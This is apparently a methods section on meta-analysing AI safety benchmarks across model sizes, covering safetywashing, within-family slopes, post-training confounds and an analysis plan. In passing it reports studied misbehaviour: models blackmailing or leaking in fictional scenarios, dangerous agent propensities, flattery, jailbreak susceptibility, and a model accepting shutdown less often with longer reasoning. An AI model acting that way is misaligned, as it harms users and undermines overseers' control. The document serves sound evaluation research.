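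The choice of metric matters too. R-Judge asks an AI model to read records of what software agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 AI models they tested. The correlation with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also depended on the metric. The rank correlation was 0.71 for balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

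An analyst can settle most of these questions in a table before looking at any results.

| Kind of test | Outcome, with higher meaning better | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Share of safe responses | Harmful compliance |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | Share of real answers | Needless refusal |
| Demands for praise or agreement | Share of responses without flattery | Flattery |
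| Questions that invite misconceptions | Share of correct answers | Truthfulness |
| Comparisons between social groups | Closeness to equal treatment | Bias |
| Questions about hazardous knowledge | None | Separate report on dangerous capabilities |

### Safetywashing and its successors

Many safety scores rise with general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the two are related. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

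Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation. They took this sum as each model's capability score and calculated its rank correlation with each safety score, setting the signs of the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

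| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Responses that people prefer (two tests) | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Lack of social bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training (three tests) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
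| Avoiding flattery | −0.67 |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge (three tests) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated values below 0.40 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks track general capability closely. This share is a count, so it depends on which benchmarks they included. The 0.40 cut-off also doesn't separate benchmarks sharply, because with 26 AI models, a correlation of −0.37 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.7 to 0, even if the models are independent.

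Later work supports the central warning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so a larger AI model can appear less biased because it reasons better.

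However, the benchmarks that don't track capability don't all measure the same property. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked AI models quite differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* and found mostly low correlations among the benchmarks that did not track capability, except for the three jailbreak benchmarks, which agreed with each other.

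*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. One factor had tests of refusing harmful requests at one end and a test of answering harmless requests at the other. TruthfulQA belonged to a second factor, which was almost unrelated to the first.

Correlations from small groups of AI models have also proved unstable. Wang and colleagues first saw what looked like a trade-off between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven AI models. The correlation was 0.02 when they used 18 models. In a quarter of the random groups of seven they drew from the 18, it was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

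### A correlation across AI models is not a slope

Even a stable correlation between model size and safety benchmark scores across AI models does not show what happens when one developer makes a larger version of the same model, because large models tend to be newer and to come from developers with more money for safety training. The invented example below shows how much this can matter.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Safe responses |
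|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 10 | 50% and 45% |
| Y | 10 and 100 | 70% and 65% |
| Z | 100 and 1,000 | 90% and 85% |

Across all six AI models, size and safety have a rank correlation of 0.68, and a single line through the results rises by 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. Yet within every family, the larger version is 5 points less safe. The analyst can recover this by giving each family its own intercept:

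yₘ = αⱼ + βxₘ + eₘ

Here yₘ is the safety score of AI model m, from family j, xₘ is the logarithm of its size, and eₘ is the error. Because αⱼ accounts for the differences between families, β depends only on comparisons between models in the same family. In the example, β is −5.

Real data show similar changes. Wang and colleagues measured how often AI models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, those with better scores on knowledge tests tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. With 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. Among models from the same developer, it was positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged close to zero. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general ability.

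*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gives an example that compares languages instead of model sizes. Across ten AI models in ten languages, higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (r = −0.47). Removing each model's average and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03. The overall pattern came from differences between models and between languages, so it gave no reason to expect a model to be safer in the languages it knew unusually well.

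*Safetywashing* is still useful for showing which safety scores a developer could raise simply by building a more capable AI model. But its rank correlations should not be pooled with slopes, because they mix differences within model families with differences between families.

### Size and post-training change together

Comparing model sizes within a family can also mislead, because developers rarely give every size the same post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training can affect safety far more than size does.

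In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which an AI model lists the harms a response might cause, works out their consequences and then answers within limits designed to prevent them. They used 2,652 harmful prompts about professional ethics in finance, law and medicine. AI judges rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, which converts to a safety score from 0% to 100%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 47% with no special instructions and 94.5% after training in the method.

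Kim and colleagues also fitted a line to each family's safety scores against the logarithm of size, once with the InvThink prompt and once with an ordinary safety instruction.

| Family | Slope with InvThink prompt | Slope with safety instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −0.4 |

Larger models were safer in all three families with either prompt. But at Qwen3's slope of 4.0, even a fiftyfold increase in size would raise the safety score less than half as much as the training did.

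The results don't show that InvThink makes safety improve faster with model size. The slopes differ by 0.9 on average, but with three model families the 95% interval runs from −6.1 to 7.9. Kim and colleagues say the advantage in slope depends on the model family. InvThink had the highest safety score at nearly every size, so a flatter slope does not make the method worse. Reports should therefore give scores at stated sizes as well as slopes.

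Gemma 3 is also the family whose larger versions gave more unsafe responses to Deniz and colleagues' prompts. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different prompts, instructions and judges. But neither result supports the general claim that Gemma 3 becomes safer or less safe as it grows.

Testing base models, the versions before post-training, helps separate the effect of size from the effect of post-training. Ren and colleagues did this for flattery and found that the correlation with capability was almost the same in base models (−0.66) as in chat models (−0.67), so post-training is unlikely to be the main reason for that pattern. Researchers who can train their own models can go further and give every size the same post-training.

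### Two comparisons from 8,830 responses

Most developers of large commercial AI models do not release base versions, so outsiders have to compare finished products. An audit from June 2026 shows that such comparisons can reveal little about the effect of model size, even with many responses. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations on 350 prompts that invited flattery, agreement with false claims or approval of bad behaviour. Each version answered with no special instruction, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a long reasoning procedure. An AI judge rated the 8,830 responses for flattery from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

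| Generation | Pro (larger) | Flash (smaller) | Pro compared with Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 0.23 worse |
| 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 0.06 better |

The audit included no Pro version of generation 2.0. Keough gives p-values below 0.001 for both differences, but the tests treat all the responses as independent, even though the same 350 prompts recur throughout. Keough estimates that the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and that the published confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide.

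More prompts would fix that problem but would not add comparisons between sizes. Each generation has one contrast between Pro and Flash, and the two products may differ in training data and post-training as well as size. If positive values mean less flattery, the two contrasts are −0.23 and 0.06. Their mean is about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −1.93 to 1.76 (one degree of freedom) on a scale four points long. An analyst would also need the parameter counts of both products to turn the contrasts into slopes.

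Pro's small advantage in generation 3.0 also depends on the prompts. When users demanded praise and the AI model had no special instruction, the two versions of Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 3.19 and 3.29, while Flash scored 2.64. On those prompts, the larger versions were clearly worse in both generations. The short instruction reduced the average score across all eight versions from 2.21 to 1.16, more than four times the overall difference between Pro and Flash in either generation.

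A difference of 0.06 is also small compared with the effect of changing the judge. The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which had the best score of the eight versions. It rated responses about 0.5 points higher than DeepSeek V3 did in a batch covering all three generations, but only 0.02 points higher in a later batch of responses from Gemini 3.0 Flash. On the 73 responses that people also rated, the judge's flattery scores had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the human scores. The human ratings are themselves a weak check, because the five raters were Keough, three relatives and one other person.

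Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash on flattery, but the order can reverse on a different kind of safety test. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives Pro a safety score of 0.63 and Flash 0.65 on 670 English prompts, a difference small enough to be chance. On prompts in four languages, the gap is larger and favours Pro, which scored 0.60 to Flash's 0.53.

### Longer reasoning is a different scale

Some recent work uses "inverse scaling" to mean that performance declines as a model reasons for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes with the number of reasoning tokens an AI model writes before it answers. On simple counting questions with irrelevant mathematics added, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own reasoning length and each question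 had five distractors, its accuracy was 70% for the shortest responses and 30% for the longest.

On questions about whether an AI model would accept being turned off, the share of accepting responses fell from 60% to 47% in Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% in OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues focused on this task because its trends were clear. Results on most of their other safety tasks were flat or noisy, so the decline in Claude Sonnet 4 is not typical.

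These slopes should not be pooled with slopes on parameters or training compute, because they measure how longer reasoning changes one AI model's answers rather than comparing models of different sizes. The two trends can also differ on the same task. Gema and colleagues found little inverse scaling with reasoning length on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize.

Reasoning length can still affect a comparison of model sizes. If the larger model reasons for longer by default, its score reflects both its size and its longer reasoning. The analyst should give every model the same reasoning budget, or test each one with both a short and a long budget and record the budget as a moderator.

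### One safety trend or several

There is a reasonable case for pooling all the safety results. Whether to adopt a larger AI model is a single decision, and a larger pool contains more tasks. If the slopes differed widely, readers could tell from the large τ.

The main difficulty is that the overall average depends on how many tests of each kind researchers happen to have written, which should not affect a conclusion about safety. Suppose larger versions refuse more of everything, so that the slope is 0.40 on harmful requests and −0.40 on needless refusal. The average is 0.20 with six tests of harmful requests and two of needless refusal, but −0.20 if those counts are reversed.

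The leaderboard of fixed tests that Deniz and colleagues examined has a similar problem. Its overall safety ranking had almost no relation to the ranking on their new harmful prompts (Kendall's rank correlation −0.02), but the correlation rose to 0.67 after they left out the two tests of wording. They report the same problem in HELM Safety, another leaderboard, but the evidence there is mixed. HELM's test of needless refusal correlated negatively with the new prompts (−0.51), but its overall average correlated slightly better with them (0.60) than its average for refusal tests alone (0.51). The comparison also covered only ten AI models.

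Pooling results within a narrower construct has better support. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed refusals in MultiJail, a multilingual test of harmful prompts on many subjects. The strongest factor was about seven times as strong as the next by the usual measure. This suggests that AI models good at refusing one kind of harmful request in MultiJail tend to be good at refusing the others.

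However, results can still differ widely among tests that share a narrow label. In the privacy tests by Deniz and colleagues, a small version of GPT-5 revealed personal details in none of its responses to database-style requests, but in 93.4% of its responses when asked to paraphrase a confidential document. An average of these two rates would not describe the model's behavior on either task.

All of this evidence concerns how AI models rank on different tests, which isn't quite the same as how their scores change with size. Two tests could rank models differently and still have similar slopes. A meta-regression with construct as the moderator would test directly whether the slopes differ.

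Pooling results separately for each construct is the better default. An overall average can be a useful addition if the analyst sets each construct's weight in advance and explains the choice. A company running a public chatbot and one running a research tool might reasonably choose different weights, and readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the average from the separate results.

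### Many small gains and one severe loss

Even when it makes sense to pool the tests, averaging lets gains on some offset a loss on another. Suppose 19 tests have a slope of 0.10 and a twentieth, on requests for help with a biological weapon, has a slope of −1.50. The average is 0.02, a slight improvement, but few people would consider the overall change an improvement. If every unsafe rate starts at 1%, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers it to about 0.9% on the 19 tests and raises it to 4.3% on the twentieth.

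Ren and colleagues argue that greater capability may make an AI model more truthful but also increases the potential for catastrophic misuse, so overall risk does not necessarily fall.

A list of the tasks that worsened is therefore useful alongside the mean. It differs from vote counting because the analyst draws no conclusion from the number of tasks listed. For each task, the list should give the slope with its interval, the unsafe rates at the smallest and largest model sizes, and how serious the harm is. Because of regression to the mean, the analyst should retest these tasks on new prompts before drawing firm conclusions.

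The list should also include declines that are not statistically significant, because a small test can miss a serious harm. Kim and colleagues observed no harmful actions in 100 trials of an agent in a simulated company, but point out that the true rate could be as high as 3%. For severe harms, it is better to decide in advance how large an increase is tolerable, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive and the AI model needs more testing.

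### An analysis plan

The following plan is for a mixed set of safety results from several families of AI models. The analyst should complete the first three steps before seeing any slopes.

1. Write down the question, including the scale variable and the kind of comparison. One example is "Within a family, how do the odds of a safe response change per tenfold increase in parameters?" State whether the AI models are base or post-trained versions, and fix the instructions, languages and reasoning budget. If the real choice is between two products, compare those two directly and do not present the difference as an effect of size.

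2. Set the sign of every outcome so that positive means better. Keep harmful compliance and needless refusal apart, and use the distance from the ideal value where neither direction is better. Convert ratings to a share of acceptable responses if possible, with a cut-off chosen in advance. Check how AI judges' ratings compare with people's, and avoid using one of the tested models as the only judge.

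3. Define the pools by reading the prompts and scoring rules, since labels such as "safety" or "bias" are not reliable enough. List the tests in each pool and combine near-duplicates. Put slopes on reasoning length in a separate analysis, and leave out correlations across AI models. If an overall average is necessary, set the weight of each pool now.

4. Fit a random-effects model to each pool, with terms for the task, the family and the individual AI model if the data allow. Where every answer is available, a single regression on the answers is usually better. With only two or three families, limit the conclusion to those families.

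5. Test a few moderators chosen in advance, such as post-training, language and the presence of a safety instruction. Vary them on the same AI models where possible. Use meta-regression for those that nobody can vary, and check first whether they occur separately often enough to compare.

6. For each pool, report the average slope with its confidence interval, τ, the prediction interval, and the numbers of tasks, families and AI models. Give the safe-response rates at the smallest and largest sizes. Add the list of worsened tasks, with the tolerance for each severe harm and whether the results rule out a larger increase. Name any planned tests whose results are missing.
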